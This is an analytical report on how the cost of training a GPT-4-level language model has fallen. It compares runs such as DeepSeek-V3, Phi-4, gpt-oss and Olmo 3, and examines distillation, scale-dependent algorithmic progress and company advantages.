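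The chip-hours DeepSeek reported fit the model's design, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted them too. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. With 37 billion as N, the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its own formulas to the design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% below what DeepSeek reported.

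The run cost $5.6 million, 14 times less than the $78 million it would have cost to rent the chips for GPT-4. It used 6.4 times fewer operations, and each operation cost 2.2 times less. Better methods therefore account for about 70% of the halvings in cost, close to the three quarters that Scharre's rates imply.

### How it compares with the original GPT-4

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the GPT-4 scores come from *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a rival Chinese family of models. The MMLU and HumanEval scores it gives for GPT-4 match those in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The last two rows use GPT-4 scores from Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, a page that collects the model's results.

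| Test | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 before fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.7 | – | 59.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 83.1 | 87.5 | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.9 | 61.6 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 89.3 | – |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0 | 65.2 | – |
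| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 95 | 88.9 | – |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 88 | 84.9 | – |

DeepSeek-V3 is ahead on knowledge, science and harder mathematics, and somewhat behind on school mathematics, coding and two older tests of common sense. Fine-tuning probably closed the gap in coding, since the finished model scored 82.6 on a version of HumanEval that covers eight programming languages. The developers did not all run the tests in the same way. DeepSeek trained its model after these tests became public, so its training text may have included some of the questions.

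A combined score depends less on any single test. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, GPT-4 has an index score of 126 (interval 122 to 134) and DeepSeek-V3 has 133 (interval 130 to 138). DeepSeek-V3 was therefore at least as good as GPT-4 and probably better. Epoch AI rescales the index from time to time, and its page on GPT-4 now gives 122, so the comparisons below all use that table.

### Cheaper runs

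Few developers publish their chip-hours, but Epoch AI estimates training compute for many models. DeepSeek-V3 cost about $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, and applying that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates gives a rough cost for other recent models. This probably underestimates most of their costs slightly, because DeepSeek trained in a fast 8-bit number format that nobody had previously shown to work at that scale.

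By this method, the cheapest model with a clear lead over GPT-4 is Microsoft's Phi-4, which came out two weeks before DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, worth about $1.6 million, and gives it a score of 131. DeepSeek's previous model, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, took about as much compute and scored 124, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4's score.

OpenAI may have trained a GPT-4-level model for even less. In August 2025 it released two models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller one "almost 10x fewer". At $2 per H100-hour, that is $4.2 million for gpt-oss-120b and roughly $450,000 for gpt-oss-20b. The larger model scores 141, far above GPT-4. If the smaller one also matches GPT-4, it is the first GPT-4-level model whose final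 training run a university could afford.

The evidence on gpt-oss-20b conflicts. OpenAI's release announcement described it as comparable to o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model that scores 142 on the index. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, measured its MMLU score at 69%, far below GPT-4's 86.4%. But the same evaluation gave the larger gpt-oss-120b 66%, which is hard to reconcile with that model's index score of 141, so the test settings probably lowered both results. The evaluation also found both models stronger in mathematics and physics than in the humanities and professional subjects. Most likely, gpt-oss-20b is better than GPT-4 at reasoning but weaker on factual knowledge.

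Olmo 3 is the most useful run for an outsider to study because its developer, a Seattle nonprofit called the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes its training data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version occupied 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 preferred to report elapsed time because a price based on chip-hours leaves out a lot. Its total includes the time spent testing the model between stages and at least a day lost to unstable machines during the last stage. DeepSeek's total has no visible allowance for such delays, so the real difference between the two prices is larger than it looks.

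Epoch AI's table has no score for Olmo 3, but the model probably matches GPT-4. Ai2 found it to be the best fully open model of its size, and Magistral Small, a somewhat smaller reasoning model from Mistral, scores 133 in the table.

Other low prices don't belong in the comparison. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $0.53 million on its M1 model, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, shows that this covered only the last stage of training, three weeks of reinforcement learning. It left out the cost of the earlier model MiniMax started from and of training that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

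Developers can also pay far more than they need to. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B of July 2024, or $62 million at $2 an hour. The model scores 129, below both Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Within six months, developers paid between $1.6 million and $62 million for a model at or slightly above GPT-4's level, and affordability forecasts are about the bottom of that range.

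There is no comparable price for 2026, because by then hardly anyone was aiming for GPT-4's level. Developers used the savings to train better models (the performance effect). For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took only slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 and scores 146.

The best hint of what a GPT-4-level model now costs to train comes from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash of February 2026, which scores 145 and uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute is unknown, but Alibaba's similarly shaped Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP ten months earlier. If Qwen 3.5 Flash took a similar amount, training a model far better than GPT-4 now costs about $1.1 million, and training one that only matches GPT-4 should cost much less. However, Alibaba may have trained Qwen 3.5 Flash on more text or used the outputs of its larger models.

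### Who has trained one

The table lists the most informative training runs for each type of actor, including some that fell short of GPT-4's level. Prices marked "est." are based on compute estimates, and the others on chip-hours at $2 each. For Falcon-180B, an older model, the estimate uses the rate MosaicML charged its customers in 2023.

| Date | Model | Developer | Final run | Index score | GPT-4-level? |
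|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | State laboratory (United Arab Emirates) | $18 million (est.) | 111 | No |
| April 2024 | Phi-3-small | Large firm (Microsoft) | $360,000 (est.) | 121 | Just short |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Mid-size firm (DeepSeek) | $1.7 million (est.) | 124 | Borderline |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | Large firm (Meta) | $62 million | 129 | Yes |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | Large firm (Microsoft) | $1.6 million (est.) | 131 | Yes |
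| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mid-size firm (DeepSeek) | $5.6 million | 133 | Yes |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Large firm (OpenAI) | $4.2 million | 141 | Yes |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Large firm (OpenAI) | $450,000 | none | Disputed |
| September 2025 | Apertus-70B | Swiss universities and national computing centre | $12 million | none | Unproven |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Firm with a university (Zhipu and Tsinghua) | $7.4 million (est.) | 141 | Yes |
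| November 2025 | Olmo 3 32B | Nonprofit (Ai2) | $2.75 million | none | Probably |

Mid-size firms have trained GPT-4-level models alone, as expected from the affordability figures. DeepSeek is the clearest example. Mistral, then a young start-up, did so in July 2024 with Mistral Large 2, which scores 128 but used about as much compute as GPT-4. Ai2 has probably done so too, on a budget in the same class.

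No university is known to have trained a GPT-4-level model alone. Tsinghua University is credited with one, GLM-4.6, alongside the company Zhipu, but the run cost several times the university class's $1 million upper limit. Universities in Lausanne and Zurich built Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the training of the 70-billion-parameter version at about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. A university could not have paid for that from an ordinary research budget.

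Apertus probably fell a little short of GPT-4's level. It has no index score, but Meta's Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which had the same number of parameters and somewhat more training compute, scored 123 and 126. The Swiss team also had less experience than Meta.

A state with $100 million could pay for DeepSeek-V3's final training run about 18 times over, yet there is no clear case of a state institution training a GPT-4-level model by itself. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used more compute for Falcon-180B than DeepSeek later used for DeepSeek-V3, but the model scored 15 points below GPT-4. Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, may have come closer. Epoch AI lists the company's Metabrain model among 33 trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly all from private companies, but gives no test results for it.

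Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that all but a handful of states can build only part of a national AI capability. The cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for them. States can realistically control where models run, what data they use and who governs them, but most can't train new ones at the leaders' pace.

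That argument concerns the frontier, and GPT-4's level is far easier to reach. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips for about two months. Many states could rent or buy that many, so neither money nor the concentration of chips explains why they haven't matched GPT-4. Falcon-180B suggests that a lack of know-how was part of the reason in 2023.

Individuals are nowhere near. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, $10,000 buys about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of what Phi-4 took.

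### How the forecasts did

Scharre's projection of $4 million for 2024 was about right. DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million to train and was probably better than GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V2 cost perhaps $1.7 million and was possibly a little worse. A model exactly at GPT-4's level would have cost an amount between the two. Phi-4 cost $1.6 million, so if the projection was off, it was probably too high.

The projection of $250,000 for 2026 is plausible, but no published run confirms it. None of the runs above clearly matched GPT-4 at that cost. The closest are gpt-oss-20b, which cost nearly twice as much and whose ability is disputed, and Phi-3-small, which cost about $360,000 and scored five points below GPT-4. Both came out well before 2026, however. If the cost of a run like Phi-4's has fallen even 2.5-fold a year since December 2024, as the cost of a GPT-2-level model did, it would be about $260,000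 at the end of 2026.

Friedberg predicted the price correctly. DeepSeek-V3 appeared ten days after his 18-month deadline and cost close to the bottom of his $5 million to $10 million range. At $3 per GPU-hour, closer to what a small customer might pay, the run would have cost $8.4 million, still within his range. But he overestimated how far the cost would fall. It fell 7- to 18-fold, depending on the estimate of GPT-4's cost, rather than the 40- to 80-fold his figures implied. His looser prediction, a fall from $100 million to $1 million by June 2026, came true only if gpt-oss-20b counts as GPT-4-level.

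The next table shows how fast the cost fell per year between GPT-4's release and each of four later training runs, as a test of the fourfold rate. It uses two starting points, the lowest estimate of GPT-4's cost and the cloud price.

| Later run | From $40 million | From $78 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: $5.6 million | 3.0x | 4.4x |
| Phi-4, December 2024: $1.6 million | 6.3x | 9.2x |
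| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025: $450,000 | 6.5x | 8.6x |
| Olmo 3, November 2025: $2.75 million | 2.7x | 3.5x |

A fourfold yearly fall in cost fits DeepSeek-V3 well, and that model has the best evidence for both its cost and its ability. The $78 million column is the fairer comparison for that run because both prices assume rented chips. DeepSeek-V3's rates drop to between 2.7x and 3.7x a year if the count starts at the end of 2022, when GPT-4 existed but OpenAI had not released it. The data can't distinguish a fourfold yearly fall from a threefold or fivefold one, but every rate in the table is faster than the 2.5x a year for GPT-2.

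The two fastest rates are the ones to treat with the most caution, because Phi-4's training cost is an estimate, gpt-oss-20b may not qualify, and both models come from companies that already had much stronger ones to learn from.

### Whether cheap runs depend on expensive ones

A developer can train a model on text written by a stronger model, a practice known as distillation. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without its developer having to pay for the stronger model's training. If all the cheap runs worked this way, their prices would show how little it costs to copy GPT-4's ability, but would be weaker evidence of what it costs to create that ability from scratch.

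DeepSeek did use distillation when it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 1.5 million examples. An internal version of its reasoning model R1 produced the answers for mathematics, coding and logic. The older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the other answers, which people then checked. The $5.6 million does not include the cost of training those two models.

This matters little for the comparison with GPT-4, because DeepSeek-V3 already beat GPT-4 on MMLU, BBH and MATH before any fine-tuning. The examples also came from DeepSeek's own models. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since web text from 2024 presumably contains a lot of writing by ChatGPT and similar systems, and no developer can filter out all of it.

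The objection is stronger for the cheapest runs. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text from other models, and OpenAI said at release that its most advanced internal models had informed the training of gpt-oss-20b. By contrast, Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024 and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic had little reason to economise, so this doesn't show that training without such a model has to cost that much. Still, excluding Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b raises the lowest well-supported price in 2024 from $1.6 million to $5.6 million.

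The lower price suits a forecast of what a university or firm would pay for a GPT-4-level model in 2026, because it can also use the outputs of stronger models. The higher price is more relevant to an actor that can't get those outputs. It is also more relevant to an estimate of how fast training methods improve, because some of Phi-4's apparent algorithmic progress comes from someone else's earlier spending.

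### Why so few who can afford it do it

Anyone can already download a better model than GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released for free download in June 2024, scores within a point of GPT-4 on the index. An individual could thus obtain a GPT-4-level model in 2024, about four years before they could train one for $10,000 on Scharre's trend. Free models have improved quickly since then, and Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026. GPT-4 now ranks 187th of the 248 models in the index, so a university that spent $250,000 on matching it would get a worse model than it could download for free.

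Instead of training a model from scratch, many buyers train an existing one further. Singapore's national programme did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to build its SEA-LION models, which handle Southeast Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 chip-hours, or some $150,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took nearly 80 times as many chip-hours.

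This weakens the record as a test of the forecasts, because if hardly anyone wants to train a GPT-4-level model, the absence of cheaper runs is poor evidence that such models cost too much to train. The prices above are best read as upper limits on the minimum cost. One developer paid $5.6 million to train a GPT-4-level model in 2024, and a determined developer might have paid less.

Money may not be the limit even for actors that want to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. An actor under export controls can have the budget for a training run years before it has the chips.

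Some reasons to train from scratch remain. Ai2 wanted a model whose data and code anyone can inspect, which is not possible with most downloadable models. States also worry about losing access to foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

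A model that a state has already downloaded can't be switched off in this way, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such models as one form of insurance, though they consider it more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. A state that expects the supply of new downloadable models to end has a reason to keep the ability to train its own, even if its first attempts are worse than what it could get for free.

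People with harmful aims could have a different reason to train a model from scratch. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text for its gpt-oss models, so someone who downloads them does not get that knowledge. If other developers did the same, the cost of training from scratch would again determine who could have a model with it.

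## Whether small budgets get the full benefit of algorithmic progress

Forecasts of when an individual could train a GPT-4-level model assume the same rate of algorithmic progress for every budget. Researchers inferred that rate from a period when training runs grew every year, and a few companies now hold much of the newest knowledge about training. A $1,000 run may therefore benefit less from better methods each year than a $100 million run, or benefit later.

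### What $1,000 buys over time

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers. The "meek" one always spends $1,000 on a training run. The leader starts with the same budget, which the paper treats as enough for a leading model in 2017, and then spends 3.6 times as much each year, the historical rate for the largest models. Both buy the same chips and use the same methods. Hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms 2.8x. After t years, the meek developer's budget buys the equivalent of (2.8 × 1.4)^t times the compute they both started with, and the leader's buys the equivalent of (2.8 × 1.4 × 3.6)^t times that starting compute.

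The paper converts compute C into loss with a short form of the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, so both developers begin with a loss of 2.55. The gap between them after t years is

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap widens at first because the leader's extra spending still lowers its loss quickly. But no amount of compute lowers the loss below 1.7, which represents the part of human text that no model can predict. The leader gets close to this floor first and then gains very little from further spending, while the meek developer still has room to improve. The gap is widest after

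t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

The table shows the gap at several dates. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how much longer it takes before $1,000 is enough to match the leader's model from that date.

| Years after the start | Gap in loss | Further wait to match the leader's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
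| 10 | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | 0.03 | 14 years |

The two columns show that after the third year, the meek developer's loss gets closer to the leader's, but each new leading model takes about 11 months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The convergence in the paper's title doesn't make any model affordable sooner. The paper's rates imply that GPT-4's training cost falls 3.9x a year, almost the same as Scharre's and Amodei's figures.

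Every budget reaches its widest gap 3.3 years after it was last enough to train a leading model, because the formula for the turning point does not include the starting budget. For $1,000 that was around 2020, and for a developer that could just afford GPT-4 at its release it was mid-2026. These dates depend heavily on the scaling law. With the exponent of 0.057 that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the gap keeps widening for about nine years rather than 3.3.

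Evidence from real models is mixed. Among models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, the best one has quickly closed in on the best model at any price. But these are prices for using models, not training them. For training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for cost, and the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing.

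### Why a small gap in loss can hide a large gap in ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text is easy to predict. Only a small share involves arithmetic, for example, so a model that has learned to add may have almost the same loss as one that hasn't.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Gundlach and colleagues fit a curve that converts loss into an MMLU score, then raise that score to the power p to represent a task with p steps that must all succeed. The more steps a task has, the longer the leader keeps its advantage. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, the first completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and the second 12%.

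The paper also calculates how much human text an ideal observer must check to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. This is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, or 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 80 after 15 years. The paper presents the increase as a sign of convergence. But 80 tokens is only a paragraph, so an ideal observer could still tell the models apart easily, though a human would need far more text.

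The paper's conclusions are least certain for training that goes beyond imitating human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has no fixed floor like the 1.7 in the formula. In contests between models, a developer with growing compute might keep extending its lead.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The meek developer's progress depends mostly on the 2.8x a year from better algorithms, but two studies from 2025 question whether a $1,000 run gets that much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, from a University of Chicago group, distinguishes compute-independent improvements, which save a similar share of compute at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which save much more in large runs but save little in small runs or even make them worse.

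The largest savings in the study's review of published results are compute-dependent. The estimated saving is 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, the design behind all the language models in this comparison, and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs. Two compute-independent methods save about 1.7 times each: rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart words are, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range.

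The group then trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one method at a time. It counted how many training steps each version needed to match the loss an unmodified model reached after 50,000 steps. A gain of 2 means the modified version needed half as many steps.

| Method | Type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
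| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both independent methods plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods reduce the work a model does to relate each word to earlier ones. They harmed the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. Their true gains in the larger model were probably a little higher than reported, because both versions ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which means a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition.

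The combined benefit of the compute-independent methods wasn't constant either. It fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so some improvements may favour small budgets. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the group could not test mixture of experts, the compute-dependent method most relevant to GPT-4-level models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose researchers include all three from the Meek Models paper, measured the effect over a wider range. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs, a design that Transformers replaced after 2017, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As training compute C increased, the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Because the Transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer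 to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a notable model in 2023, gives three sources of progress since 2012:

- The change from LSTMs to early Transformers saved a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla scaling law saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else the team included saved a factor of 2.6.

The total gain from algorithmic progress is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000x. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20x, or 1.3x a year, which is slower than hardware progress.

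Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain to anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year, even when the curves still fit the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

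How quickly GPT-4 becomes cheaper to train depends on the cause of past algorithmic progress as well as its rate. If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained larger ones, their methods would still have seemed to improve every year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves 63% a year against LSTMs and 0% a year against ordinary Transformers. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so its training cost falls only through improvements on the methods OpenAI used in 2022.

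### The rate that applies to a GPT-4-level run

A new method makes a GPT-4-level model cheaper to train only if it works at the amount of compute such a model needs at the time. The original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by the end of 2024 a model at that level needed roughly 10²⁴. The compute needed must fall much further before an individual can afford to train one, so the methods that matter will increasingly be ones that help in small training runs.

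The next table shows how much this could slow progress. Its figures are based on a straight line, on logarithmic scales, through the study's totals for 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The compute for each budget assumes DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation.

| Budget | Compute | Algorithmic gain, 2012–2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20x | 1.3x |
| $1,000 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1,100x | 1.9x |
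| $10,000 | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2,500x | 2.0x |
| $100,000 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 5,900x | 2.2x |
| $1 million | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 14,000x | 2.4x |

The very slow progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP applies to training runs that cost about two cents. Even the smallest individual budget buys 60,000 times as much compute, and at that scale algorithmic progress has historically been 1.9x a year, somewhat below the 2.8x in the Meek Models paper.

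GPT-4-level models show no slowdown in algorithmic progress so far. DeepSeek-V3 used 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4 and came out 21 months later, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Phi-4's gain was 5.9x a year, partly because it trained on text from stronger models. Both runs used around 10²⁴ FLOP, so they are good evidence about mid-size firms and fair evidence about universities, but not evidence about individuals.

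The best evidence for small runs comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlapped, so the combined reduction was about 15-fold, or 1.57x a year. This is slightly below the 1.9x a year that contributed to GPT-2's falling cost, but that rate also includes gains from fuller use of the chips.

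A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP costs less than $20, so 1.57x is probably too low for a $1,000 run. The experiments also left out text written by other models and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Patel and Han suspect that better text helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from poor text as well. If so, small budgets benefit less than large ones from new designs but more from better data.

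*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong post, estimates much faster progress. For each score on a combined benchmark index, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that score. That compute typically fell 16x to 60x a year. In GPT-4's score band, it fell 8.6x a year from March 2023 to July 2025, but leaving out any single model gives a rate between 7.8x and 33x, depending on which one.

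This directly measures what the forecasts need, but the index heavily weights recent kinds of tasks that GPT-4 wasn't trained for. Developers may also have trained newer models for the benchmarks, and many of these models use more computation when answering, which the training figures omit. A model with only 1.2 billion parameters helps set the trend in the next score band, and it is unlikely to match GPT-4's breadth of knowledge. The post also deliberately includes models that learned from stronger ones, so it overstates progress for a buyer who can't train a model that way.

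Epoch AI estimates progress from all sources, including later stages of training, at 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In one of its examples, at a scale close to a university's budget, the small gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

The last table shows estimates of how long the cost of a GPT-4-level training run takes to fall from $1 million to an individual's budget. Hardware improves 1.4x a year in every row.

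| Algorithmic rate below $1 million | To $10,000 | To $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8x, as at large scale | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
| Slowing from 2.4x to 1.9x, as in the previous table | 4.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 1.57x, as in Patel and Han's small runs | 5.8 years | 8.8 years |

A forecast that uses the large-scale rate throughout may therefore be one to four years too early for a $1,000 buyer. The error is much smaller for universities, because their runs are close in size to those that have already shown fast progress.

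The same evidence is relevant to limits on training compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such limits may not keep advanced abilities scarce for long, since small runs keep improving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a fixed cap on the size of training runs would work better than people assumed, because developers below the cap would gain little from new methods if most of them need scale. The disagreement is about how fast efficiency improves at a fixed amount of compute. Using an earlier version of the LSTM study, Forethought finds that efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months rather than every seven, and that nearly all of that gain came from the one-time change to Transformers.

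### What leading companies keep to themselves

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows the best methods, but leading companies had begun to withhold theirs by 2024, as Scharre warned. If outsiders learn each new method a year late but keep learning at the same rate, they can afford to train a given model about nine months later than calculated. The delay is less than a year because they still benefit from cheaper hardware as soon as it is available.

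Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the advantage of individual companies. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and treated each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as the sum of the effects of training compute, release period, developer and factors specific to that model. They then converted each effect into an equivalent amount of compute.

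Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. Nearly all of this gain came by the middle period, late 2023 to mid-2024, so the data show no steady yearly rate. Individual companies' advantages were often just as large. Meta, Google and Alibaba needed roughly five to seven times less compute than small developers to get the same score. Microsoft needed about 60 times less, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times less.

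A small developer without such an advantage has to wait for general progress to make up the difference. At 3.9x a year, that takes 14 to 17 months for a factor of five to seven, and three years for a factor of 60. A university that budgets from the price of Microsoft's Phi-4 could therefore be far too optimistic.

These factors reflect engineering skill, better data and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, as well as secrecy. Using a stronger model as a teacher probably explains much of Microsoft's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less than Microsoft or Meta, but their advantages are not statistically distinguishable from zero in the study, partly because their training compute is known only from outside estimates. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, so even companies that know the methods don't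 always get the full benefit.

The study finds that private methods matter more for cheap models than for frontier models. At the frontier, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years, and company advantages contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. That would be a problem especially for small buyers, who depend on these savings.

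However, developers of downloadable models published a great deal in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek described its mixture-of-experts design, its 8-bit training and a form of attention that needs less memory. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) lists that form of attention and the Muon training method among the larger technical changes that were coming into wider use. Ai2 went further and released the data and code for Olmo 3. For the earlier OLMo 2, it had also published the best settings for a series of small models, which saves developers with small budgets many test runs.

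Patel and Han found progress of 1.57x a year using only published recipes and public text, so outsiders could have had at least that much despite this secrecy. Downloadable models have trailed closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, which suggests that other companies soon find or replace most secret methods. But those companies have far larger budgets than a university, and some may learn from the leaders' outputs instead of rediscovering their methods.

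Training data is harder for outsiders to replace than model designs. Most developers of downloadable models don't release their training text. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the text companies commission from human experts makes training more efficient only for those who own it. A university can copy DeepSeek's design from a paper, but it would have to pay for comparable expert data itself, which the price of a final training run doesn't include.

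## The projection recalculated with the rates of 2026

Scharre's projection started from an estimate of what GPT-4 cost and used rates measured up to about 2023. A forecaster in December 2026 can start from DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the chip-hours used to train it, and can use newer estimates of both rates. The new estimate of algorithmic progress is much higher than the old one. Purchase prices for chips have improved a little faster than before, but rents have risen for much of 2026.

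### A higher estimate of algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The 2024 study behind Scharre's rate, also led by Ho, estimated a 2.7-fold yearly fall. That study measured how well models predict text, while the newer one uses benchmark scores and so also captures gains from fine-tuning and other later stages of training.

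No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models soon reach the top of each one. The paper therefore puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

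The next step is to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much ability (C) rises with ln F, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each generation by the same recipe at different sizes, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed, ln F can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means the compute needed can fall by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

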